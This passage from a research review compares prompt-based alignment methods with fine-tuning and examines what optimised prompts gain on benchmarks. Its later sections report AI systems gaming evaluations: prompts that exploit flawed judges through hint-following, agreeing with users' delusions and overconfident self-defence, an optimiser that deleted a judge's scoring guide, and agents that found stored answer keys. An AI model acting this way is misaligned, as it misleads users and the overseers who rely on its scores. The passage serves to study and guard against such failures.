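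$$\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature $T$ of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. As $T$ approaches 0, it always takes the most probable token. Another setting, the repetition penalty, lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, which stops the model from looping.

Lin and colleagues ran URIAL at a temperature of 0 with a repetition penalty. When Zhao and colleagues used the same settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on MT-Bench's first questions without a prompt and 7.00 with URIAL. The unprompted model scored 6.52 in another run, so repeating a test can shift the result by about a tenth of a point. The unprompted model did much worse at higher temperatures, while the fine-tuned model did about equally well at every setting they tried.

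A base model is probably more sensitive because it gives many unsuitable tokens a small chance. If each token had a 1% chance of sending the answer off course, the chance of this happening at least once in 300 tokens would be $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Always taking the most probable token avoids most of these errors, and fine-tuning makes unsuitable tokens less probable.

The prompt still helps when the settings are good. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge to compare a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjusts the result for length. On that test, the Mistral model won 2.9% of comparisons without a prompt and 8.2% with URIAL.

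The generation settings may also affect how much DRPO appears to improve a model. Ponce and Etchegoyhen used a temperature of 0 and a mild repetition penalty, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.45 with no examples. Singla and colleagues reported only 1.83 for the similar Llama 3 8B with a basic prompt. The judges and prompts also differed, so the cause of the gap is uncertain, but a low starting score makes any later improvement look larger.

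### What the examples contribute

Zhao and colleagues tried every combination of URIAL's three examples, with and without its written rules. The rules made no clear difference to the MT-Bench scores, just as DRPO's optimised system prompt added little once the examples were in place. But MT-Bench has no set of malicious requests, where the rules probably matter more, as Lin and colleagues' safety scores suggested.

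They then changed how the examples paired questions with answers. These are scores on the first question.

| Contents of the three examples | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each question with an unrelated answer from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Each question with an answer from a different category | 4.13 | 3.73 |
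| Each question with its correct answer | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Showing the model three answers without their questions helped nearly as much as showing both, so the model mostly seems to pick up what a good answer looks like. But when the examples paired questions about one kind of task with answers to another kind, the model did much worse than with no examples.

Using more than three examples can help, but only up to a point. Zhao and colleagues took extra examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 detailed answers written by GPT-4 Turbo to requests that combine two skills, such as planning a training programme and using digital tools. Scores on the first question rose as they added examples, then levelled off at between 10 and 30. Llama 3.1 8B could fit more than 200 in its prompt, but its score dropped slightly after 100. Ponce and Etchegoyhen also found that the best number depended on the model.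 In English, 12 examples narrowed the gap between prompted and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 0.76 to 0.48 and put EuroLLM 9B 0.06 ahead of its fine-tuned version. With 24 examples, the smaller EuroLLM failed badly, probably because the prompt nearly filled the 4,096 tokens it can read.

Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding more at random. Zhao and colleagues used a greedy search: they tested 100 SkillMix examples one at a time as a fourth example for URIAL, kept the best, and repeated this for a fifth and a sixth. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 6.95 to 7.61, 7.77 and then 7.81, closing about two thirds of the gap to the fine-tuned model's 8.27. Mistral 7B v0.2 rose from 7.00 to 7.52 with the fourth example and gained nothing from the next two.

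Part of this gain is probably due to the winner's curse, because the search chose examples by their scores on the same 80 questions used in the final test. GPT-4 Turbo judged the search and GPT-4 judged the final test, which guards against one judge's biases but not against examples that happen to suit those questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, adding all three chosen examples to URIAL raised the win rate from 7.3% to 8.2% for Llama and from 8.2% to 8.6% for Mistral. In a separate experiment on the same benchmark, three random SkillMix examples without URIAL's own gave win rates of 11.6% for Llama and 12.5% for Mistral.

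The chosen examples did not transfer reliably to other models either. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar search for Mistral with a different set of examples, then tried the chosen examples on Llama 2 7B and Mixtral. Depending on how many examples they added, scores on the first question changed by between −0.09 and +0.38 for Llama and between −0.49 and +0.30 for Mixtral. They suggest that the best examples depend on a model's pre-training, and that URIAL may do poorly on recent models because its examples were not chosen for them. If so, there is a good case for optimising examples for each model, but DRPO optimises only the system prompt this way.

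Adding examples to the prompt can also make a fine-tuned model worse. URIAL's prompt lowered the MT-Bench score of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 from 7.92 to 7.58 on the first question and from 7.18 to 6.48 on the follow-up. DRPO's prompts did improve fine-tuned models on just-eval-instruct, but mainly in depth and engagement, which MT-Bench does not score separately.

### The same data in the prompt and in training

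Comparing URIAL with a developer's finished chat model helps someone choose between them, but it is a poor comparison of prompting and fine-tuning, because the chat model learned from far more data than URIAL's three examples. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave both methods examples from the same source, SkillMix. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B v0.2 and Llama 3.1 8B on between 3 and 4,000 examples, and separately put up to 50 examples in Mistral's prompt and up to 250 in Llama's. They repeated the experiment with several random selections of examples and averaged the results.

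On first questions, prompting and fine-tuning performed almost equally well for Mistral with up to about 50 examples. With more examples, only fine-tuning could keep improving. For Llama, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best score, which took only 20 or 30. If a developer has 20 good examples and expects mostly single questions, putting the examples in the prompt is at least as effective as training on them.

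The result was the opposite on follow-up questions. Fine-tuning on more examples improved the answers, and Mistral nearly reached the level of its developer's chat model. Adding examples to the prompt made the answers worse, eventually worse than the base model's with no examples. Every SkillMix example is a single question and answer, so neither method used examples of follow-ups, but only the benefits of fine-tuning carried over to conversations.

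Data quality affected both prompting and fine-tuning. Both scored much lower with examples from Evol-Instruct, an older and less carefully selected dataset, than with examples from SkillMix, so the point at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting could also differ for another dataset.

How long each method's influence lasts may partly explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues measured how far each method moved next-token probabilities away from the base model's on 25 questions. URIAL's prompt changed them considerably for the first few tokens of an answer and hardly at all after that. Fine-tuning produced a lasting change, even with three examples.

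Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* by removing the examples after the model had written ten tokens. On AlpacaEval, with an older OpenAI model as the opponent, Mistral 7B's win rate was 62.0% with the examples throughout and 62.8% when they were removed. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 42.5% and 42.1%. The examples apparently had most of their effect within the first ten tokens. But on just-eval-instruct, removing them lowered Llama 2 13B's score for depth from 4.37 to 3.60, so some models need the examples for longer.

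The full version of their method, PICA, also stores some of the model's internal activations while the examples are present and reuses these activations once the examples are removed. Human annotators preferred Mistral 7B with PICA to Mistral's fine-tuned version in 35.4% of comparisons and preferred the fine-tuned version in 24.1%. They also preferred Llama 2 13B with PICA to its chat version, by 34.6% to 21.3%. This is some of the better evidence for aligning models without training, because people made the judgements, but it comes from two older models, and PICA changes more than the prompt.

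### Teaching a prompt to handle follow-ups

Zhao and colleagues suspected that URIAL did poorly on follow-up questions because each example in its prompt ends after one answer. The model may copy that pattern instead of building on its previous answer. To test this, they had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to each example.

| Prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2: follow-up score | Llama 3.1 8B: follow-up score |
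|---|---|---|
| Base model with no examples | 5.68 | 5.17 |
| URIAL's three single-question examples | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| The same three examples with follow-ups | 5.68 | 6.44 |
| URIAL plus three SkillMix examples with follow-ups | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| Fine-tuned model | 7.21 | 7.73 |

The best prompts closed 58% of the gap for Llama and 46% for Mistral, but only when a line of text separated the single-question examples from the two-turn ones. Without that line, the SkillMix version scored 6.43 for Llama and 5.88 for Mistral. Using six two-turn SkillMix examples instead of three did not help further.

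Better single-question examples can also improve answers to follow-up questions. Hua and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B scored higher on MT-Bench's second turn with RIDE's restyled examples than with URIAL, but the third model they tested did not.

Applying this to DRPO wouldn't require a new kind of search. Some of its 16 examples could be short conversations, and the evaluator could score both the first answer and a follow-up. As published, DRPO uses single queries in both its search and its tests, so its scores don't measure how well the prompt works later in a conversation.

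### Twenty preference pairs against a thousand

MT-Bench tests general chat, but a prompt may do better when it only has to convey one well-defined standard. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) tested this by turning 20 preference pairs into a system prompt and comparing it with DPO training on 1,000 pairs.

Unlike DRPO, spec learning uses preference labels, so it does not test alignment without them. It tests the prompt as a medium, that is, whether a page of text can carry what training would otherwise store in the weights. (The developers of the prompt optimiser GEPA have made a similar comparison with reinforcement learning, which the next section covers.)

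The method has four steps:

1. A language model called the proposer reads the 20 pairs and writes rules that could explain why one answer in each is better.
2. The software groups similar rules and removes duplicates.
3. It tests the remaining rules on other pairs and ranks them by how often they apply and how well they predict the preferred answer.
4. Another model turns the best rules into a system prompt of 150 to 300 words.

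Krishnan and colleagues used seven datasets. Some cover narrow tasks, such as writing Python code without errors or avoiding security flaws, while the broadest, HH-Helpful, covers whatever people asked an assistant. They applied both the prompt and DPO to Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, which was already fine-tuned. For each of about 100 new queries, a judge model, GLM-5.1, compared the answers in pairs. It judged each pair three times, with the order of the answers varied, and the majority verdict counted.

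The compiled prompt beat DPO on all seven datasets, with a mean win rate of 0.75. The table's last column is a consistency check, explained below, and does not come from the paper.

| Dataset | Prompt beats original model | DPO beats original model | Prompt beats DPO | Prompt against DPO, as implied by the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions (Stack Exchange) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
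| Python code | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Admitting factual limits | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Maths | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Code security | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Psychotherapy answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| General helpfulness | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| **Mean** | **0.70** | **0.71** | **0.75** | **0.49** |

The method did poorly on general helpfulness, where the prompt beat the original model in only 55% of comparisons, which could easily be chance, while DPO beat it in 70%. The finished prompts suggest that this is because some instructions for general helpfulness apply to few queries. The Python prompt includes instructions to use correct argument order and consistent types and to avoid typos, which are relevant to nearly every query in that dataset. One version of the general helpfulness prompt includes an instruction to give "specific food recommendations",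 presumably because one of the 20 pairs was about food. DRPO's advice about authorial intent probably arose in the same way.

### How much the win rates can show

The first three columns of win rates are hard to reconcile. The prompt and DPO had almost the same mean win rate against the original model (0.70 and 0.71), but the prompt won three quarters of the time when the judge compared the two directly.

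The formula that reward models use to predict preferences gives a way to measure the mismatch. If the prompt beats the original model with probability $a$ and DPO beats it with probability $b$, the prompt should beat DPO with probability

$$\frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b) + b(1-a)}$$

This gives a mean of 0.49, which would be a draw. The formula assumes that each version of the model has one fixed quality, but real win rates can differ from its predictions because different versions do better on different queries. Still, a reader would not guess from the comparisons with the original model alone that the prompt had beaten DPO by a wide margin on any dataset.

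Some verdicts are inconsistent even on a single query. The judge might prefer the prompt's answer to DPO's, DPO's to the original model's, and the original model's to the prompt's, which leaves no best answer. Deciding the three comparisons by coin toss would produce such a cycle 25% of the time (2 of the 8 possible outcomes). Krishnan and colleagues found cycles on 13% to 25% of queries, depending on the dataset, and the rate for general helpfulness was no better than chance.

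Changing the judge also reversed one result. With Gemma 4 31B as the proposer, the prompt for general helpfulness beat DPO in 58% of comparisons when GLM-5.1 was the judge, but in only 29% when a Gemma model was. This reversal is harder to dismiss because a Gemma judge would probably favour a prompt that a Gemma model had helped to write. On the other six datasets, the prompt beat DPO in at least 60% of comparisons with either judge. The evidence for prompting over DPO is therefore much stronger on narrow tasks than on general helpfulness.

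There is little evidence that GLM-5.1 judges well. On 20 pairs about admitting factual limits, it agreed with the known preference 12 times, and random guessing would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. It also gave no usable verdict on about 70% of the psychotherapy comparisons, possibly because it avoided sensitive material, so that row uses fewer than 40 queries.

Some of Krishnan and colleagues' choices favour the prompt. For each dataset, they reported whichever of three proposers did best against DPO in the same test. Using any one proposer throughout gave a mean win rate between 0.69 and 0.71, so choosing afterwards added roughly 0.04 to 0.06 to the headline figure. They also tried only one DPO recipe, which they did not tune. It trained a small adapter for three passes over the data. A better recipe, or more than 1,000 pairs, might have let DPO match the prompt.

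The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the rules in it. In preliminary tests with the Gemma judge on five datasets, a prompt written as a flowing description of an expert beat DPO in 70% of comparisons, while the same rules in a numbered list beat it in 47%. For psychotherapy, the win rate fell from 60% to 11%. Changing the number of pairs given to the proposer also had erratic effects. The prompt about admitting factual limits beat DPO 93% of the time when the proposer was given 20 pairs, but 27% with 30 pairs. Because the results varied so much, a developer would need to test a compiled prompt before relying on it.

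The experiment also lacks a prompt that someone wrote without seeing any preference pairs. On the Python dataset, the judge identified the better answer 98% of the time even without the compiled rules, so telling the model to write careful, correct code might have achieved much of the gain. On code security, the rules raised the judge's accuracy from 45% to 67%, which is better evidence that the pairs supplied new information. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) found that a prompt search guided by a model's comparisons did nearly as well without labelled data as with it on 6 of 9 tasks, so labels may add little when the standard is easy to describe.

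### Where a prompt is enough

These comparisons favour prompts for narrow tasks whose standards fit in a paragraph, and training for broad helpfulness and longer conversations. A rule such as "use the correct argument order" applies to thousands of programming queries, but no list of such rules covers everything that makes an answer helpful. DPO can learn from preferences that nobody has put into words. Longer conversations and broad helpfulness are separate problems. Two-turn examples recovered about half of what URIAL lost on follow-ups, but Krishnan and colleagues found that the prompt for general helpfulness did not clearly beat DPO with any number of pairs they tried, from 10 to 50.

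This division can become less clear when a model does more computation for each query. In *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model write several answers to a query, compare the best with the worst, and use its own criticism to write better ones. After two rounds, a version of Llama 3.1 70B with only supervised fine-tuning beat Meta's fully trained version on nearly all the benchmarks they used, which covered instruction following, safety and maths. Written criticism replaced preference training on these broad tasks, but the method still needs a trained reward model to rank the answers, and it repeats the whole process for every query.

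Researchers have not yet run the same range of tests on reusable prompts from label-free searches. Zhao and colleagues, and Ponce and Etchegoyhen, tested URIAL but not DRPO, so an optimised prompt might have narrowed some of the gaps they found. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a newer label-free search that picks prompts by having a model compare the answers they produce. The paper covers reasoning tasks and single-turn question answering, and leaves conversations to later work.

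## Can a model improve itself this way without outside judgement?

DRPO needs no new preference labels, but people and a stronger model supply most of the judgement in its search. Later methods let a model rewrite its own prompts, and some work well, though the best-tested check the results against known answers. When a language model's ratings are the only check, a search can raise the score while the answers stay the same or get worse.

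### Where judgement enters DRPO

Singla and colleagues write that DRPO aligns a model without human supervision. They also say that earlier self-alignment methods, such as that of Sun and colleagues, still needed some because they relied on carefully written rules or in-context examples. By that standard DRPO needs supervision too, since it starts from fourteen written criteria and three hand-written examples.

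| Part of DRPO | Who supplied the judgement |
|---|---|
| Sixteen starting examples | People wrote three, for URIAL; GPT-4 Turbo wrote the rest |
| Fourteen scoring criteria | Singla and colleagues |
| Rules for what a system prompt should contain | Singla and colleagues |
| Scores, comments and rewrites | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Check of the finished prompts | Singla and colleagues, who read them and found no severe problems |
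| Marks on the final test | Another version of GPT-4 Turbo |

The fourteen criteria include all six qualities that just-eval-instruct measures, so people had already decided much of what "better" would mean before the search began. Every score from the evaluator, GPT-4 Turbo, also draws on human judgement, because OpenAI trained its GPT-4 models on human feedback.

DRPO needs no new preference labels, the feature that matters most to a developer with a small budget, but it does involve human judgement. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the feedback and the revisions in every experiment that Singla and colleagues report, so whether a model can align itself this way is untested. Running DRPO on GPT-4 would have come close to a test, but they report GPT-4's score only with a basic prompt.

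The examples further weaken the case for self-alignment. They produced most of the improvement, and GPT-4 Turbo revised them without seeing anything the target model had written. Much of DRPO's improvement therefore comes from a weaker model imitating a stronger one.

Singla and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They expect small models such as LLaMA-7B to gain less because the optimised prompts are complex. They leave it to others to try different optimisers, including open ones. They also warn that inaccurate rewards could lead to undesirable behaviour, and call for systematic ways to check them. So far, people have checked the finished prompts only by reading them.

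### GEPA: a model that rewrites its own instructions

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt optimiser that comes closer to self-improvement. The optimiser starts with a simple prompt and a set of tasks with known answers. In each round, the model attempts three tasks. A language model then reads a full record of each attempt, including the reasoning, any searches and the score. It works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same three tasks, the optimiser tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

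GEPA chooses which prompt to revise next using scores on individual tasks, not just averages. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, and prompt B solves only task 4. A search that keeps only the prompt with the best average would discard B, although B contains a lesson that A lacks. GEPA instead keeps a Pareto set, which includes every prompt that has the best score on at least one task, unless another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on some. It then picks a prompt from this set at random, weighted by the number of tasks on which each has the best score, so A has a 75% chance of being revised next and B has a 25% chance.

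On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and a beam search that kept four prompts raised it by 5.1. DRPO also uses beam search, so a Pareto set might improve it, but only if DRPO's scores for single queries are reliable.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and adjusts the model's weights to favour answers that score above the group's average. These are the results for Qwen3 8B.

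| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer: finding evidence for a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA: answering without leaking private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench: following exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025: competition maths | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

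GEPA beats GRPO by about 6 points on average, but more than 90% of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the model has to search for documents. On the other four tasks, the lead averages less than a point, and GRPO clearly wins on one of them, competition maths.

GEPA also used up to 35 times fewer rollouts (scored attempts at a task) than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, while GRPO's whole run took 24,000. GEPA's whole run took 3,593. Over whole runs, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, depending on the benchmark.

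Unlike DRPO, GEPA did not rely on a stronger model to revise prompts. Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini each revised their own, and Qwen3 8B used 17 to 90 calls per task to do so. The prompts Qwen3 8B wrote for itself also helped GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model, raising its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for the prompts GPT-4.1 Mini wrote.

GEPA's outside judgement comes from labelled data. On HotpotQA, it used 150 training questions and 300 validation questions, and the feedback listed the relevant documents that the model had failed to find. The benchmarks measure task performance rather than alignment. Only PUPA, which rewards good answers that reveal little personal information, resembles an alignment goal. The experiments show that a model can turn accurate feedback into better instructions, but they don't test whether it can produce accurate feedback about its own answers.

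### Comparing answers without a key

*Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes SPO, a method that needs no known answers. It starts with a basic prompt and a small set of questions. A language model takes the best prompt so far and the answers it produced, and writes a new prompt. SPO collects answers with the new prompt, and a language model compares the two sets to select the prompt that better meets the task's requirements.

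PrefPO, the search by Singhal and colleagues that did nearly as well without labels on most of its tasks, works similarly but rewrites the losing prompt. It draws two prompts from a pool, and a language model compares their outputs against criteria written by a person. The optimiser then uses the model's comments to write the new version, which it returns to the pool.

Choosing between two answers avoids the ties that a five-point scale produces, but it doesn't remove errors that the judge makes consistently. More comparisons reduce the effect of random errors, but they make the wrong choice more likely if the judge usually favours the worse prompt. In a hypothetical case where a judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, a majority vote over 25 questions would pick the better prompt about 85% of the time. If the worse prompt makes the model sound more confident, and this misleads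 the judge so often that it is right only 40% of the time, the same vote would pick the better prompt about 15% of the time. Adding questions would lower that percentage further.

If the same model writes and judges the answers, some errors are likely to be systematic. A model that has learned a false claim will tend to repeat it in both answers and fail to mark it as an error in either.

### How well models write prompts

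A search also depends on the model that writes the revisions. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to write better revisions. It reads ten attempts by another model, gpt-oss-20b, each marked right or wrong, and writes a prompt to correct the failures. The reward is the share of those questions that gpt-oss-20b gets right with the new prompt. A program checks the answers. The table shows gpt-oss-20b's accuracy with prompts from different writers, including two frontier models from mid-2026.

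| Writer of the prompt | Enigmata: logic puzzles | BIG-Bench Extra Hard: reasoning | PlanBench: planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline prompt) | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B before training | 40% | 20% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | 23% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 22% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B after training | 52% | 28% | 47% |

The trained model beat much larger ones on two of the three benchmarks, so the frontier models had not written the best possible prompts. But it learned to write better prompts from a program that had the right answers, so this method also relied on outside judgement.

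In another of their experiments, which bears more directly on self-improvement, each model saw how its own prompts had performed and revised them. Every gain was under 3 points except the untrained Qwen model's on PlanBench, which was about 9 points, on prompts that had been poor to begin with. When all the models instead revised the untrained Qwen model's prompts for the logic puzzles, the trained model's revisions gained 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0 for Claude Opus 5.

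A model's first attempt seems to include most of what the model can come up with, and revising it seems to add little unless training has made the model a better writer. Repeated self-revision may therefore stall quickly. However, the experiment covers only one round, and the models were writing for gpt-oss-20b rather than for themselves.

The skill also transferred unevenly. Prompts from the model trained on logic puzzles raised the larger gpt-oss-120b's scores by 12.3 points on average, but slightly lowered the scores of three models from other families. On a logic benchmark that none of the training covered, the trained models reached 53% to 54%, while GEPA reached 66%. GEPA could try many prompts and keep the one that scored best on labelled validation questions, which helped more on this benchmark than skill at writing a single prompt.

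### When a search has a usable signal

Even a good writer cannot improve a prompt if the scores fail to distinguish good prompts from bad ones. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, worked out when this happens. Suppose that a search tries $N$ system prompts on one question, with $M$ attempts for each, and marks every attempt right or wrong. Let $p$ be a prompt's chance of success, $v$ the average of $p(1-p)$ over all the prompts, and $s^2$ the variance of $p$ from one prompt to another. The expected variance of the measured scores is then

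$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\frac{v}{M} \;+\; s^2$$

The first term is the variance due to luck, and the second is the variance due to real differences between prompts. If two prompts succeed 50% and 60% of the time, then with one attempt each the first term is 0.1225 and the second is 0.0025, so luck accounts for 98% of the variance. With 128 attempts each, the first term falls to about 0.001, which is smaller than the second.

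Gao and colleagues found that with 128 attempts per prompt, real differences between prompts explained most of the variation in their scores on IFBench, but luck still explained most of it on AIME. Searching for better prompts also helped more on IFBench. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the small model Qwen3 4B to write system prompts for another copy, which answered the questions. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.5% on IFBench, but only from 47.0% to 47.2% on AIME 2025. GEPA gave similar results, with 39.1% on IFBench and 46.9% on AIME.

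More training questions did not help on AIME. A prompt that helps with one problem may hurt with another, so the prompts' average scores become more alike as the set grows. Gao and colleagues therefore selected the questions on which candidate prompts differed most. Training on two problems from the previous year's competition raised accuracy on AIME 2025 to 54.0%, but this was the best of several selections. Another pair gave 50.1%, and training on one problem gave 47.8% or 45.0%. A smaller model gained at most 1.4 points. On IFBench, where one good prompt helps with most questions, using fewer questions made the result worse.

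They also compared the prompts themselves. Their method's prompt contained general advice about thinking aloud and exploring alternatives. GEPA's contained a formula for one kind of geometry problem, which looks memorised from a training question. DRPO's advice about authorial intent may be a milder case of memorisation.

Open conversation probably resembles AIME more than IFBench in this respect, because requests for poems, tax advice and burglary tips call for different instructions. DRPO's published scores are consistent with this, since system prompts from different search methods scored almost the same. The comparison is only an analogy, because Gao and colleagues analysed right-or-wrong scores, while DRPO uses ratings.

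### What judges reward by mistake

A judge can be inaccurate without misleading a search. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same amount to every score but still ranks the answers correctly. The harmful errors are those that favour some answers over others, because a search can produce more of the favoured kind.

Models trained with RLHF tend to write longer answers when they raise their score by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task well. *ODIN* (2024), a study of RLHF, used answer length as a sign of this behaviour, known as reward hacking. In their prompt search, Hua and colleagues made their examples longer and friendlier, and the measured benefit of each example rose more than fivefold. Some of that gain may reflect better answers and some the judge's taste.

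Polished work can hide faults from a model acting as judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt searches on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. The judges gave too much weight to tidy structure, good names and helpful comments in code, and too little to defects that would appear only when the code ran. Raghavendra and colleagues found much the same with maths, where GPT-4o rated the chatty model above the accurate one.

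A judge may also give higher scores to text in the style of its own model family. DRPO would be especially exposed to this bias, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote or rewrote every example that the target model imitates, and another version of GPT-4 Turbo scores the results. The scores could therefore overstate the improvement. Singla and colleagues used no judge from another family, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

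### Prompts that exploit the score

Let $\hat{J}$ be the score that a search maximises and $J$ the true quality of the answers. The clearest sign of trouble between one step $t$ and the next is

$$\hat{J}_{t+1} > \hat{J}_t \quad\text{while}\quad J_{t+1} < J_t$$

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) created this situation deliberately by running GEPA on three tests whose scores had a known flaw. They measured true quality separately.

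| Test | What the model should do | What the flawed score rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, half with a misleading hint | Give the correct answer | Giving the hinted answer when there is a hint |
| Users who ask whether a delusional idea is true | Answer sensibly | Agreeing with users who trust AI, and answering sceptical users sensibly |
| Word chains, with a request to list possible faults | Build a valid chain and criticise it honestly | Convincing the judge, which also reads the model's comments on its own work |

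GEPA's prompts generally raised the flawed score, increased cheating and lowered true quality. In the word-chain test, confidence can fool the judge. A model that admits a weak link draws the judge's attention to it, so the search favours prompts that make the model defend every link.

The result shows that a prompt can contain an exploit, but not how often an ordinary search would find one. In these runs, Biddulph and Carroll told the optimisers to look for exploits because GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 seemed reluctant to suggest them otherwise. An optimiser's alignment training may therefore offer some protection, and DRPO could also benefit from earlier human feedback in this way.

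Other exploits appeared without anyone asking for them. In one search that Wahi describes, a prompt change raised a judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

Wahi had an LLM judge rate code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores based on expert ratings. The optimiser replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose with no ratings in it, and the software filled the gaps with a default rating of 3. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the original judge's 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search kept the instructions with the placeholder.

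In other cases, agents found stored answer keys and passed 100% of their tests, though their true pass rate was 68%. An error in the reference labels also led an optimiser to delete correct compliance rules. These are one engineer's observations on test sets of at most 100 cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

Pan and colleagues reported in 2024 that models can exploit a flawed score through repeated feedback, without any change to their weights. A reusable prompt makes this problem worse in one respect, because an exploit found while answering one query affects every later query.

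### Reading the prompt for signs of cheating

A prompt is at least readable. Biddulph and Carroll found that when a model cheated often, its optimised prompt usually described the trick plainly. Models that had learned the same tricks through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning. Removing the lines describing the trick from the prompt reduced the cheating and raised true quality, with no retraining. A language model did the editing after being told which trick to remove, so the result doesn't show that a reader would recognise an unfamiliar one.

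Some of a model's faults do not show up in the optimised prompt. In an early version of the word-chain test, the model hardly ever criticised its own work under any prompt, so there was no reason for the optimised prompts to mention self-criticism. DRPO has the same weakness. If a model is already overconfident and the evaluator scores confident answers highly, the finished prompt may not mention confidence, and someone reading it would not notice the problem.

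Readable text can also have unpredictable effects. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and searched for harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. One prompt added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to ordinary instructions for a maths test. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it copied the answer placeholder at the end of its responses instead of filling it in.

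### Safeguards against a flawed judge

The easiest precaution is to have a model from a different family score the final test. This removes any favouritism towards the family that guided the search. It can also reveal fragile results. One of the comparisons by Krishnan and colleagues, for example, reversed when the judge was changed. Changing the judge does less to correct biases that many models share, such as favouring longer responses.

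Another option is to revise the judge's criteria during the search. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that fixed criteria can miss kinds of answer that appear only during optimisation, and that developers should test a reward on the answers the optimisation produces. DRPO's criteria vary with the query but do not respond to signs that the search is exploiting them. Automatic revision has its own risks, as the deleted scoring guide showed. Wahi also rewrote a judge's scoring guide over six rounds, with diminishing returns. The only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge gave its output.

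Simple mechanical checks can catch some of the worst failures. In the system that Wahi now uses, a change must pass a set of fixed rules before a judge's approval counts, and the software undoes the change if the measured pass rate falls. A check that the output contained ratings would have rejected the empty scoring guide. Wahi also includes a few test cases that can't be passed honestly, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Rules like these work better for contracts and code than for advice to a worried tenant, where no program can check whether the answer is good.

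For open conversation, the remaining safeguard is to have people judge a sample that the search has never used. This need not be expensive. Biddulph and Carroll validated their judges with two people who labelled 120 items each. The judges agreed with these people on 88% of labels, and the two people agreed with each other on 93%. DRPO could keep its label-free search and add a check of this size at the end, though the method as a whole would then use some human labels.

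### An experiment that would test self-alignment

A proper test would keep the search method, seed queries and number of calls the same, and change only the model that supplies the feedback and writes the examples and system prompt.

| Who writes the feedback and the prompt | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The target model, without seeing any answers or feedback | How far general knowledge of good prompts goes (the control) |
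| The target model, using its own feedback | Self-improvement |
| A model of similar strength from another family | The value of an independent view |
| A stronger model | Transfer from a stronger model, as in DRPO |

If prompts optimised with the target model's own feedback beat the control, the model has learned something from judging its own answers. If only prompts optimised with the stronger model's feedback beat it, the process should not be called "self-alignment". The control is important because a capable model can write a sensible system prompt without any search, and DRPO's experiments never compared its finished prompts with a prompt written that way.

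The target model would have to write the sixteen examples too, because otherwise GPT-4 Turbo's answers would supply most of the improvement before the comparison began. Each search should also run several times to average out chance.

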